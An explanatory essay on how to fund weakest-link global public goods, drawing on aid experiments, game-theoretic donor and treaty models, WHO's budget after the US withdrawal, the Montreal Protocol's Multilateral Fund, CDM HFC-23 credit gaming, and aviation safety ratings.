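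A donor could avoid this trade-off by giving money that the recipient may use only for the public good. The money would be spent at local prices without being diverted to other uses. But Jayaraman and Kanbur note that this requires an effective contract, with penalties if the recipient breaks it. Even then, the recipient could cut its own existing spending on the good, just as it can with help in kind.

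### An experiment with 140 students

Lei and colleagues tested both kinds of help with 140 students at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand between March 2004 and March 2005. Each student played 30 rounds by computer with the same anonymous partner. Each pair started every round with 10 francs (the experiment's currency) between them, and the payoffs followed the utility formula with A = 10 and a = 2/3. Under weak inequality, the rich player started with 6.25 francs and the poor player with 3.75. Under strong inequality, they started with 8.25 and 1.75. The researchers called the players Type A and Type B in the instructions so that opinions about rich and poor countries would not affect their choices.

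At the start of each round, both players simultaneously decided how much to give the other. In some sessions they gave money, which the recipient could use as it liked. In others they gave in kind, and the gift went straight into the recipient's contribution to the public good. After seeing the gifts, both players simultaneously decided how much to contribute themselves, and the smaller of their two total contributions set the level of the public good for both. Donors could not attach conditions to their gifts. In two other versions, donors could choose which kind of help to give each round.

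The players could only give and contribute whole francs, so the predictions differ from the formula. The rich player's best strategy was to give 1 franc under weak inequality and 3 under strong inequality. Either way, the level would be 3, with payoffs of 27 for the rich player and 25 for the poor one. The kind of help should have made no difference.

According to the payoff tables, players who reliably matched each other without any gifts could have reached a level of 2 under weak inequality, with payoffs of 25 and 19. Under strong inequality they could have reached a level of 1, with payoffs of 19 and 9.

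Players were mostly still learning in the first ten rounds, so the averages below cover rounds 11 to 30. Net aid is what the rich player gave minus what the poor player gave.

| Inequality | Kind of help | Students | Net aid | Level of the good | Rich player's payoff | Poor player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Money | 36 | 0.894 | 2.419 | 23.5 | 22.0 |
| Weak | In kind | 20 | 0.935 | 2.200 | 22.1 | 20.3 |
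| Weak | Donor's choice | 20 | 0.905 | 2.360 | 23.1 | 21.5 |
| Strong | Money | 22 | 2.818 | 2.455 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| Strong | In kind | 22 | 2.727 | 2.768 | 25.7 | 23.1 |
| Strong | Donor's choice | 20 | 2.920 | 2.890 | 26.4 | 24.2 |

Donors gave roughly the right amount under weak inequality and slightly too little under strong inequality, but the level still stayed below 3 in every version. Money worked better than help in kind under weak inequality, but worse under strong inequality. After allowing for the size of the gifts, help in kind lowered the level by 0.32 under weak inequality and raised it by 0.31 under strong inequality.

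Under strong inequality, both players earned far more than the 19 and 9 available without aid. Under weak inequality, the donors earned less than the 25 they could have earned by giving nothing and matching at 2. A referee pointed out to Lei and colleagues that pairs could have reached the same level without any aid as they did with help in kind. But every version of the experiment allowed gifts, so it is unclear whether the players would have matched any better on their own.

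To explain the results, Lei and colleagues measured waste from mismatched contributions separately from waste due to excessive private spending. Under weak inequality, mismatches wasted 0.32 more units per round with help in kind than with money. This is probably because the ideal gift in kind covered only one of the three units the poor player's side needed, so both players had to contribute to that side and make their combined total match the other side. After a gift of money, each player was responsible for one side.

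Under strong inequality, an in-kind gift of 3 covered the poor player's whole share, so that player had nothing to decide. With money, the poor player needed to contribute 3 of its 4.75 francs but often gave less. Private spending was higher with money than with help in kind, by 0.33 for poor players and 0.24 for rich players.

If the donor contributed 3, a recipient that diverted aid and contributed only 2 cut its payoff from 25 to 22. Doubt about whether the donor would match, or a mistake, therefore seems a better explanation than greed.

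Rounding to whole francs also affects the result. By the exact formula, the donor in the strong-inequality case should supply 2.25 units in kind and the recipient should add 0.42, but rounding changed these amounts to 3 and 0. The advantage of help in kind therefore comes from a case in which the donor supplied everything, and it might shrink if the recipient still had to add a little.

Each comparison between money and help in kind also involved only 22 to 28 pairs. What a pair did in one round surely influenced the next, so hundreds of rounds are weaker evidence than hundreds of independent observations would be. Two extra sessions under strong inequality, where players got a new partner each round, had consistent results.

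### Why donors may choose help in kind anyway

Donors who could choose mostly gave in kind, whether or not it worked better. Under weak inequality, they gave in kind 212 times and money 67 times over the 30 rounds. Giving in kind lowered the level by 0.24 and combined welfare by about 6% compared with rounds in which they gave money. Under strong inequality, they gave in kind 264 times and money 34 times, and nobody gave money in the last ten rounds. In this case, giving in kind raised the level by 0.46 and combined welfare by about 9%.

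Lei and colleagues suggest that donors wanted control over how recipients used the aid. Batista, Silverman and Yang (2013) found something similar in urban Mozambique, where people decided how much to share with the person closest to them outside their household. They shared more when they could give goods as well as cash, and their answers afterwards suggested they wanted to control what the recipient did with the gift. If governments feel the same way, they might give less if they could give only money. Help in kind could then do more good overall, even if it is somewhat less efficient.

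Students playing for an average of about NZ$20 cannot show how states would behave. Lei and colleagues say their experiment tests a mathematical theory and does not capture the complexities of international politics. Each player knew both sides' payoffs exactly and benefited from their own decisions. A minister who diverts health money may benefit while the public is worse off, so diversion by governments could be much worse than it was in the laboratory. But governments, unlike the players, can negotiate before they act.

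The experiment also left out much of what makes help in kind succeed or fail. A donated unit was always as useful as one the recipient supplied. In practice, foreign staff may not speak the language, and donated machines may break down without spare parts. Only experience carried over between rounds, so the players could not invest in capacity building. Training laboratory staff might achieve little in the first year but still do more than both alternatives over ten years, because it lowers the recipient's costs long afterwards.

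There was also only one possible donor in each pair, so no donor could leave the bill to another.

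## Dividing the bill among the parties able to pay

Countries that can afford their own shares of a weakest-link good have little opportunity to free ride. Sandler shows in *COVID-19 Activities* that free riding returns when poor countries need others to pay for their shares, because each rich country might leave another to pay.

### Two donors and four poor countries

Sandler's game has two countries that can pay, A and B, and n poor countries that can contribute nothing. Every country needs one unit of the good, which costs c. If all of them have one, each gets a benefit of b, and if even one goes without, nobody gets anything. A and B decide at the same time whether to pay for the poor countries' units, with these results:

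- If neither helps, both get 0.
- If only one helps, it buys its own unit and n others, and nets b − c(n + 1).
- The country that leaves the bill to the other buys only its own unit and nets b − c.
- If both help, they split the cost of all n + 2 units, and each nets b − c(n + 2)/2.

Suppose b is 20, c is 5 and there are four poor countries. In each cell below, A's result comes first.

| | B does not help | B helps |
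|---|---|---|
| **A does not help** | 0, 0 | 15, −5 |
| **A helps** | −5, 15 | 5, 5 |

If B helps, A gets 15 by leaving the bill to B and only 5 by sharing it. If B does not help, A gets 0 by doing nothing and loses 5 by paying alone. A therefore never helps, and neither does B. This is the prisoner's dilemma again. If A and B had shared the bill, they would have gained 5 each and the four poor countries 20 each.

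The result depends on the assumption that a country that agrees to help will cover the whole bill if the other backs out. Suppose instead that A promises to pay half only if B pays the other half. If B refuses, A's offer lapses and B gets nothing, so B does better to accept and net 5.

Conditional promises work less well with three possible donors. If all three share the bill, each nets about 8.3. If one refuses, the other two still gain 5 each by going ahead, while the one that refused gets 15. The donor that refuses therefore has little reason to believe the other two if they threaten to cancel.

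### When one country will pay alone

A larger benefit can make a country willing to pay alone. If b is 28, a country that pays alone nets 28 − 25 = 3, which is better than nothing. Each country would net 13 if they shared the bill, and a country that left the bill to the other would net 23.

Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. It has two stable outcomes, one in which A pays for everything and one in which B does. Each country may try to convince the other that it will never pay. If they cannot agree on who pays, they may end up in a third equilibrium, in which each helps with a probability of 3/13, or about 23%. Both then refuse 59% of the time, leaving the poor countries with no help in those cases.

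In general, a country is willing to pay alone if b is greater than c(n + 1). Sharing is not stable, however large the benefit b is, because a country whose partner is already paying saves cn/2 by dropping out.

Sandler finds that unequal benefits can determine who pays. Suppose A gets 28 from the good, while B and the four poor countries get 7 each. B would lose 18 by paying alone and 8 by sharing the bill, so B never helps pay. A knows this and pays alone. A nets 3, B nets 2 and the poor countries net 7 each. Unequal costs can have the same effect.

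This solves the problem, but A pays 25 and keeps only 3 of the total gain of 33. The arrangement is also fragile, because if A's benefit fell from 28 to 24, A would stop paying and B would not take over.

### More poor countries and more donors

Every extra poor country adds c to the bill. The table shows the effect with two equal donors, a benefit of 20 and a unit cost of 5.

| Poor countries | Paying alone | Sharing the bill | Leaving it to the other | Result |
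|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | Chicken |
| 4 | −5 | 5 | 15 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 7 | −20 | −2.5 | 15 | Helping all seven is not worth it, even together |

The donors can't save money by helping only six of the seven, because the last one would still hold the level at zero. Sandler notes that weaker-link goods do not require full matching, so donors could help some of the poor countries, or all of them a little, and still benefit. Most health aid is probably closer to a weaker-link good, so the game may exaggerate how suddenly help stops being worthwhile.

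If m countries share the bill, each nets b − c(n + m)/m. With four poor countries, that comes to 5 with two donors, 10 with four and 13 with ten. A country that leaves the bill to the others gets 15, so the gain from dropping out, cn/m, falls from 10 with two donors to 2 with ten but never disappears. Sandler concludes that having more countries able to help improves the prospects only if they coordinate.

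### Treaties with side payments

Caparrós and Finus ask when a treaty could provide that coordination. In their model, each country first decides whether to join. The members then choose the level of the good that maximizes their total payoff, while each outsider maximizes its own. Nobody can force a country to stay, so the treaty lasts only if no member would do better by leaving.

Without payments between members, no treaty that raises the level of the public good can last. The treaty would have to include the country that wants the lowest level, because that country's low contribution would otherwise limit the level for everyone. But a higher level would make that country worse off than before, so it would withdraw.

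Payments can change this. Let T be the members' total payoff under the treaty and Lᵢ what member i would get if it alone left. The treaty can give each member

Lᵢ + αᵢ(T − L)

where L is the sum of all the Lᵢ, and the shares αᵢ add up to 1. Every member does at least as well by staying as long as T is no smaller than L.

Whether T is large enough depends on how the countries differ. Suppose there are four countries, and supplying q units costs each q²/2. A country that values each unit at 2 then wants 2 units, and one that values each unit at 10 wants 10. The table compares two groups with the same average.

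| | One country wants far more | One country wants far less |
|---|---|---|
| Units each country wants | 2, 2, 2, 10 | 1, 5, 5, 5 |
| Level without a treaty | 2 | 1 |
| Level with all four in a treaty | 4 | 4 |
| Total payoff without a treaty | 24 | 14 |
| Total payoff with all four in a treaty | 32 | 32 |
| Sum of what each would get by leaving | 24 | 35.3 |
| Can the treaty of all four last? | Yes | No |

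In the first group, if any country leaves, the level falls back to 2 and all four are where they started. If the four split the surplus equally, the country that wants 10 units pays 4 to each of the others. It ends up with 20, compared with 18 without the treaty, and the others each end up with 4 instead of 2.

In the second group, the reluctant country needs 4.5 in compensation to stay. If the other three split that equally, each is left with 10.5. But any one of the three would get 11.6 by leaving, because the remaining two would still pay the reluctant country to supply about 3.7 units.

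A smaller treaty can last in the second group. One of the three keener countries alone pays the reluctant one, and the level rises to 3. This achieves a gain of 16 out of a possible 18. However, the country that pays ends up with at most 8.5, while the two outside the treaty get 10.5 each, so each of the three would rather that another paid.

The example agrees with the general results of Caparrós and Finus. A treaty is easiest to sustain when most countries want a level close to the average and one or two want far more. A single country that wants far more than the rest can be enough to sustain a treaty that includes everyone. By contrast, Caparrós and Finus note that typically only small treaties last for summation goods, because a country can stay outside and benefit from the members' efforts.

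They also find that the treaties easiest to sustain tend to achieve the least. In the example, a treaty among all four would produce a gain of 8 in the first group, where it can last, and 18 in the second, where it can't. The first group has less to gain because it already has a level of 2 without a treaty.

Caparrós and Finus think disease control may suit such a treaty, because a few rich countries want much more of it than many poor ones do, but they do not test this with data. Their model assumes that members do what they agreed and that governments never change their minds about what the good is worth. Payments like these do exist. For example, richer members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, pay into a fund that helps poorer members comply.

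### How WHO shares its costs

WHO gets part of its money from compulsory dues, called assessed contributions. According to WHO's *Assessed contributions*, the United Nations calculates each member's share mainly from its GDP. For 2026 the smallest bill was $6,890 and the largest, for the United States, was $155.6 million. A formula like this settles who should pay what, which Sandler's donors cannot do.

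But dues are a small part of WHO's income. Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap* reports that voluntary contributions made up 83% of WHO's $3.1 billion revenue in 2025. Each donor decides how much to give, so each can leave others to pay. Donors also restrict how WHO may spend the money. Only 8% of their support for its programme budget was fully flexible or tied only to a broad theme.

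Like help in kind, these restrictions give donors control, which may persuade them to give more. But they are a problem for weakest-link goods if every donor chooses the same popular countries or diseases and nobody pays for the rest.

Pooled funds, such as Gavi, the Global Fund and the Pandemic Fund, combine many donors' money in a single budget. Gavi helps poorer countries to vaccinate; the Global Fund fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria; and the Pandemic Fund pays for pandemic preparedness in poorer countries. Pooling may reduce duplication, but contributions are still voluntary, and Gavi and the Global Fund have less to spend than they aimed to raise.

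The United States provided nearly a fifth of WHO's budget, and 34% of its money for health emergencies in 2024–25, according to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization*. This resembles Sandler's case in which one country pays because it gains the most, although the size of these payments does not prove that the United States benefited greatly.

### After the United States left

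The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave WHO, and its withdrawal took effect a year later. When the country joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on condition that the United States paid its dues in full for the current year. As of May 2026, it had not paid what it owed.

The table shows how WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025), a set of draft calculations from February 2025, divided the dues for 2026.

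| Member | 2025 dues, $ million | 2026 dues, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| China | 87.6 | 137.8 |
| Japan | 46.1 | 47.7 |
| Germany | 35.1 | 39.2 |
| United Kingdom | 25.1 | 27.5 |
| All others except the United States | 253.9 | 285.1 |
| **Total without the United States** | **447.8** | **537.4** |
| United States | 130.3 | 155.6 (left out of the budget) |

WHO planned a smaller budget rather than ask the other members to cover the American share, because that would have added about 29% to their dues. Members approved a 20% rise in dues in May 2025, but under a plan they had agreed in 2022. More than half of the extra money was to come from China, whose share under the UN formula rose from 15% to 20%. Even so, the total WHO could expect from dues fell from $578 million with the United States to $537 million without it.

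WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, credited the rise in dues with sparing the organisation a more severe shock, according to PINA's *Global health systems at risk as funding cuts bite, warns WHO* (2026). But the United States and 46 other members failed to pay their 2025 dues on time, with the United States accounting for 75% of the unpaid amount.

Some countries offered more voluntary money. China promised an additional $500 million between 2025 and 2030, and Switzerland promised $80 million for 2025–28. Health Policy Watch's *Nations approve WHO membership fee increase as US exit squeezes budget* reported $170 million in new commitments to the 2026–27 budget at the May 2025 assembly, including first-time gifts from Mongolia and Cambodia.

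About half of the $500 million that China promised over five years may be money it had to pay anyway. Health Policy Watch put China's new commitment at $50 million a year, and its dues were set to rise by about the same amount, so the two together would account for the full $500 million. The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reports that China now pays the most in dues but that its voluntary donations remained low in 2025.

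Other large donors were cutting back at the same time. The United Kingdom reduced its pledge to the Global Fund by 15%, to £850 million for 2026–28. Germany cut its humanitarian aid by 47% in 2025 and its contribution to polio eradication by 19%. Germany has become the largest government contributor to WHO since the American withdrawal, but its draft budget for 2027 would cut another 15.3% from a flexible international health fund that supports capacity building in poorer countries and voluntary contributions to WHO, according to Sassmannshausen (2026) in *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding*. Germany's total budget would grow by 5.9%, mainly because of defence, so the cut reflects priorities more than an inability to pay.

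Other donors filled only part of the gap. WHO cut its planned core budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and in May 2025 it was $1.5 billion short of the lower figure. RTHK's *WHO 'still needs another US$1 billion' for next budget* (2025) put the shortfall at $1 billion that November, and by May 2026 it had fallen to $420 million.

WHO's funding had not fully recovered, because it by then expected about $3.8 billion, only 71% of what it had originally planned to spend. Its workforce was also projected to shrink from 9,401 in January 2025 to 7,360 by June 2026.

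The Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79* predicts further cuts at WHO, because it spent 10% more than it received in 2025 and has been drawing on its reserves. But in September 2026 Tedros denied that WHO was in crisis and said there would be no new wave of cuts, according to RIA Novosti's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026).

The gaps are larger in emergency work. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that emergency operations, which have a separate budget, were $553 million short in May 2026. WHO's contingency fund, which pays for the first response to an outbreak, held less than $20 million against a target of $100 million. That month, an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda became an international emergency.

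Surveillance has suffered too. Germany halved its funding for WHO's Pandemic Hub in Berlin, which works on surveillance, and plans to keep it at €15 million in 2027. UN News (2026) lists disease detection among the areas where progress remains difficult, partly because of financing. It is hard to say how much surveillance has suffered, because neither report gives total spending on it in the countries where surveillance is weakest.

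The Center for Global Development wants WHO to concentrate on global public goods and do less in individual countries, so it objects that WHO's cuts have fallen hardest on headquarters. But if surveillance is a weaker-link good, helping a country with poor laboratories also supplies a global public good. Swissinfo reports that WHO expected to lose 28% of its staff at headquarters and shared service centres, and 25% in its African region, so both kinds of work are affected.

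These events fit Sandler's unequal game fairly well. The largest payer decided that paying was no longer worthwhile, and nobody took over its share. The events fit the neutrality theorem less well, since it implies that other donors give more when one gives less. But this is only weak evidence of free riding, because governments were also under pressure to spend more on defence, and some may have cared less about global health than before. They might have cut their aid even if the United States had stayed.

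The withdrawal also shows how much WHO differs from the treaties that Caparrós and Finus describe. In the most stable treaties, a country that leaves brings the level of the public good back down for itself as well as for everyone else. WHO is smaller without the United States, but it still operates, and Americans still benefit when it helps to stop an outbreak abroad. Its main penalty for members with large unpaid dues is to suspend their vote in the World Health Assembly. Nine members had their votes suspended in May 2026, but this penalty has little effect on a country that has already left.

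## Setting conditions so that help adds effort

Donors that agree on how to share the cost can still get little for their money. A recipient may cut its own spending once help arrives, as the poorer country did in the earlier example, where the donor supplied that country's whole share. It may delay work it could afford in the hope that someone else will pay. It may even make the problem worse to attract more money. Economists use the term moral hazard for the risk that a promise of help leads the recipient to do less itself.

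### The Samaritan's dilemma

*The Samaritan's Dilemma*, a 1975 essay by the economist James Buchanan (reprinted as Buchanan, 2025), explains why a helper who foresees this may still be unable to prevent it. A small game shows the problem. A recipient can make an effort, which subtracts 4 from its own result, and a donor can help, which subtracts 3 from the donor's. The recipient's effort alone adds 6 to each party's result, help alone adds 8, and the two together add 11. In each cell below, the donor's result comes first.

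| | Recipient makes no effort | Recipient makes an effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor does not help** | 0, 0 | 6, 2 |
| **Donor helps** | 5, 8 | 8, 7 |

The donor does better by helping, whatever the recipient does. The recipient can predict this, and when helped it gets 8 by doing nothing and 7 by making an effort. It therefore does nothing, and the donor gets 5. If the donor were unable to help, the recipient would make an effort and the donor would get 6.

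The donor would like to offer help only in return for effort. The recipient would then get 7 by accepting and 0 by refusing, so it would accept. But if the recipient still does nothing, the donor loses 5 by withholding help. The threat to withhold help is more believable if the two deal with each other every year. A donor that refuses once loses 5 but gains 3 in each later year in which the recipient makes an effort, so it recovers the loss within two years. A donor with many recipients has even more reason to carry out the threat, because the other recipients are watching.

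Buchanan called this the active version of the dilemma. In the passive version, the donor would rather not help a recipient that is already making an effort. Suppose help adds only 2 to the benefit of the recipient's own effort, instead of 5. The donor then gets 6 by leaving that recipient alone and 5 by helping it. This gives the recipient a reason to delay. It nets 2 by working alone, but 8 by visibly doing nothing until the donor steps in.

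Like the donors in the earlier models, this donor acts only for its own benefit. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* notes that Buchanan assumed nothing about the helper's motives, and argues that altruism alone does not explain the dilemma. The dilemma is especially awkward for weakest-link goods, because a donor that withholds help also lowers its own protection.

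Elinor Ostrom and three colleagues applied Buchanan's game to foreign aid in 2001, according to Philanthropy Daily. How often recipients behave this way is less certain. According to a ProMarket article, the problem is common, but the evidence is not always clear. The game also depends on the recipient being able to do the work itself.

### How the Multilateral Fund sets its terms

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits substances that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The damage depends on total emissions, so protecting the ozone layer is a summation good. But if CFC factories had moved to a country outside the treaty, that one country could have undone much of the members' work, so the members had good reason to pay reluctant countries to join.

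They do this through the Multilateral Fund, which began work in 1991. Richer members contribute according to the United Nations scale, with no country paying more than 22% of the total. The fund pays only the extra, or "incremental", costs of complying with the treaty. If a refrigerator factory was about to spend $1 million on new equipment, and equipment that avoids CFCs costs $1.3 million, the fund would pay the $300,000 difference. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) lists patents, training, imported substitutes and the early retirement of machinery among the costs that qualify in its *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026).

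This rule should stop factories from charging the fund for things they would have bought anyway. The rule is weak because somebody has to guess what a factory would have bought, so the fund sets guideline costs per kilogram for many industries. It also agrees on a starting point with each country and counts reductions from there, so that a country cannot be paid twice for the same reduction.

An executive committee of seven richer and seven poorer countries approves the projects. It tries to reach consensus, but if it has to vote, a decision needs two thirds of the members, including a majority of each group. Donors therefore cannot impose conditions alone, and recipients cannot approve their own requests. This may also help with the Samaritan's dilemma, because a single donor that badly wants a project cannot waive the rules for it.

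Poorer countries also got more time. Rich countries had to stop making and using CFCs by 1996, with a few exceptions. Poorer ones had to freeze their use in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and end it by 2010. They could wait until substitutes were cheaper and better tested, but the deadlines were binding.

The schedules do create a risk of moral hazard where they set baselines using years after the agreement. In 2007, members agreed to measure poorer countries' cuts in HCFCs, a later group of refrigerants, against their average use in 2009 and 2010. A country that used more in those two years could use more afterwards. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 repeated this for HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. It calculated the baseline partly from HFC use in 2020–22 for most poorer countries and in 2024–26 for ten others.

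TEAP reports that HFC production in China and India is already well below the level required by the first cut, with India at 78% of its baseline. The first cut therefore requires little of either country, so TEAP budgets nothing for closing or converting their HFC production in 2027–29. This does not prove that either country inflated its baseline, which also includes a generous allowance based on past HCFC use.

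Countries that stayed out of the treaty had no access to the fund and also faced trade penalties. Members stopped buying CFCs from them in 1990, stopped selling CFCs to them in 1993, and restricted trade in products containing CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members agreed in 1990 to create the fund that both had demanded. Every state now belongs to the treaty.

### What the fund achieved

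According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, donors had pledged $5.14 billion by 2025, and the fund had approved $4.49 billion and paid out $3.90 billion. The fund had supported 10,584 projects in 144 countries by June 2026. Since 1991, these countries have phased out 510,094 tonnes of production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the damage each does to the ozone layer. That comes to about $8,800 of approved funding per weighted tonne.

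The world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. It is much harder to say how much of this the fund caused. The fund puts its cost at $0.07 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent avoided, and estimates that poorer countries avoided 51.1 billion tonnes between 1995 and 2021. Multiplying the two gives $3.6 billion, roughly everything the fund has paid out, so the fund seems to have reached such a low cost per tonne by crediting itself with the entire reduction.

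Some of the reduction would surely have happened anyway. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) traces the start of the phase-out to boycotts of spray cans in the 1970s, before there was a treaty. Spray cans could use cheap hydrocarbons instead of CFCs, and many electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. Rich countries gave up CFCs without help from a fund. Several poorer countries did so ahead of the treaty's schedule, which could mean that the fund's money worked quickly or that the substitutes were good enough to be adopted without it.

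Nearly every poorer country received money, so there is no unaided group to compare them with. The best evidence for the fund is that China and India insisted on it before joining. Cheap substitutes probably made the phase-out affordable, while the fund and the trade limits did more to get every country to take part. A similar fund might achieve much less where compliance stays expensive.

The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all members have met their first HFC targets, and that world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023. For most poorer countries, however, the first target was only a freeze at the baseline.

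In November 2026, members agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027–29, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The latest estimate of need, reported in allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), was $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, so the budget could leave some countries without enough help. But the fund had also been slow to spend the money it had. *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), from the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, had criticised this while noting that poorer countries were ahead of schedule on HCFCs.

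### Factories that earned more by polluting more

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) instead paid the market price for results, not the extra cost of achieving them. A project in a developing country could earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that it kept out of the air, and sell the credit to a polluter in a rich country. The most profitable projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. CDM rules counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

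According to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2010), destroying HFC-23 cost €0.17 per credit, and the credits sold for up to 70 times as much. The table shows what this meant for a factory making 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year if each credit sold for €10.

| HFC-23 as a share of HCFC-22 | HFC-23 destroyed, tonnes | Credits, million | Revenue, € million | Cost of destroying it, € million |
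|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 300 | 3.51 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| 1.1% | 110 | 1.29 | 12.9 | 0.2 |

Operators can lower the waste rate by adjusting the manufacturing process. If this factory did so, it would lose about €22 million a year.

The scheme's officials had foreseen the danger and set two ceilings. A factory could earn credits only on HCFC-22 output up to its highest annual level in 2000–04, and only for a waste rate up to 3% or its lowest annual rate in that period, whichever was lower. New factories could not take part. But *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) points out that officials announced the programme in 2003 and used data up to 2004, so owners had time to raise their baselines.

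The factories' own monitoring reports suggest that they treated the ceilings as targets. *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a formal request by the campaign group CDM Watch to change the rules, analysed 163 of these reports. At 11 of the 17 factories that had received credits, the waste rate stayed at or just above the highest rate that earned credits. Before the scheme, waste rates had varied much more. One factory began below its ceiling, then moved above it and stayed there. Another made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its annual limit, then cut back or shut down, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year.

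The best evidence comes from two factories that each had a period when they had used up their allowance and could earn nothing. Both ran at much lower waste rates in those periods. One, in China, averaged 1.1% over five months, about a third below its ceiling of 1.64%. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"*, by the scheme's own technical advisers, reports that this factory's output was normal at the time, so low production does not explain the drop.

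Two factories are a small sample, and the panel warned that waste rates also depend on the age of the plant and its catalyst. But it also found that 12 factories stopped production when they reached their limit. According to Eco-Business' *W.Bank defends controversial HFC carbon-cut plants*, the World Bank thought the evidence was insufficient. The bank was hardly neutral, since it had contracted to buy credits for about 130 million tonnes from two of the Chinese projects.

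Munnings and colleagues, who studied 12 projects in China and Mexico, make a more serious objection. They accept that factories received some credits for gas they would not otherwise have produced. But factories also destroyed gas for which they received no credits, and the two amounts probably almost cancelled out. Because buyers used the credits to justify their own emissions, the projects may have had little effect on net emissions.

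Their conclusion depends on how much HFC-23 the factories would have released without the scheme, which nobody could observe. The projections they used for developing countries total between 84,000 and 145,000 tonnes for 2002–13. If many factories stopped work as soon as they could earn no more credits, the higher projections look doubtful for those factories. Even if emissions did balance, the buyers greatly overpaid. Every eligible factory in China joined even though the government taxed the revenue at 65%. At €10 a credit, a Chinese owner kept €3.50 after tax, about 20 times the cost of destroying the gas.

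The scheme's board suspended the crediting method in 2010, after these projects had earned about half of all the credits issued. CDM Watch (2011) reports that the revision under discussion would cut the maximum credited waste rate from 3% to 1% or 1.4%. The final version set it at 1%. The European Union and New Zealand then barred their companies from using the credits.

CDM Watch had asked for a ceiling of 0.2%. Under that ceiling, the factory in the table would earn about €2.3 million, well above the €0.6 million needed to destroy 300 tonnes. It would gain nothing by producing more waste, because its actual rate would always be above the ceiling. A ceiling of 1% has much the same effect, because the lowest recorded rate was 1.1%. A factory could still gain by making refrigerant that nobody wanted, but it would gain much less.

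Weak supervision made the problem worse in Russia, which approved its own projects under a parallel scheme for industrialised countries. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) describes a factory where the waste rate for another greenhouse gas, sulphur hexafluoride, rose from 2% to 16.9% after it began claiming credits. Three of the four factories in the underlying study had lost their safeguards, and the fourth had never had any.

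The Multilateral Fund now pays far less for the same work. TEAP gives the approved cost of destroying HFC-23 as $4.19 per kilogram in Mexico and $6.28 in Argentina, or roughly $0.36 and $0.54 for the amount that once earned a credit. The fund releases the operating money in annual instalments, after an inspector has verified how much gas the factory destroyed.

Even verified reports can miss emissions. In November 2026, members noted that measurements of the air still did not match the HFC-23 emissions countries report. They asked scientists for more analysis but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

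### Help and exclusion in aviation

Aviation safety combines help with the threat of lost business. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well states supervise their airlines, including whether they have adequate laws, inspectors and licensing. A state with failings draws up a plan to correct them and may receive training and experts from ICAO and other states.

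Governments can close their airports to a failing state's airlines, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cannot do. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessments, placing a country in Category 1 if its regulator meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it does not, according to FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*. After Costa Rica fell to Category 2 in 2019, its airlines could not start new flights to the United States, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Downgrades Costa Rica's IASA Rating* (2019). The European Commission goes further and can ban a single airline, or every airline that a country certifies. Its advisers normally review the list of banned airlines two or three times a year.

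A country's threat to turn away unsafe aircraft is easier to believe than a donor's threat to withhold help in the Samaritan's dilemma. The country protects its own airports at once, whereas the donor remains exposed to the weak link. Exclusion works like the inner wall on Brooks's island. Exclusion does little for people who fly within the excluded country, and the lost revenue could leave that country's airlines with less to spend on maintenance.

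The penalty seems to cause economic harm. *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia* (Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin, 2021) examines the damage from Malaysia's fall to Category 2 in 2019 and cites earlier research that found such downgrades harmed aviation. Malaysia regained Category 1 in 2022, so its regulator evidently responded.

There is much less evidence that exclusion prevents accidents. Flying has become far safer almost everywhere, including in countries that never faced a ban. Fatal crashes are also so rare that a single country's record is weak evidence. If its airlines have one every ten years on average, three years without a crash after a downgrade would be likely even if the downgrade had no effect. A higher rating is encouraging because it shows that a regulator has improved its laws and staffing, but it doesn't measure safety itself.

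### Choosing the conditions

Payments for inputs, such as laboratories and training, are easy to check but don't reward anyone for using them. Payments for results reward use, but a recipient can profit by inflating the result if that costs less than the donor pays. HFC-23 was an extreme case, since factories could produce more of the gas at almost no cost. For disease surveillance, a payment for each outbreak reported might encourage false alarms, so a donor would do better to reward the speed of reporting and check a sample of cases.

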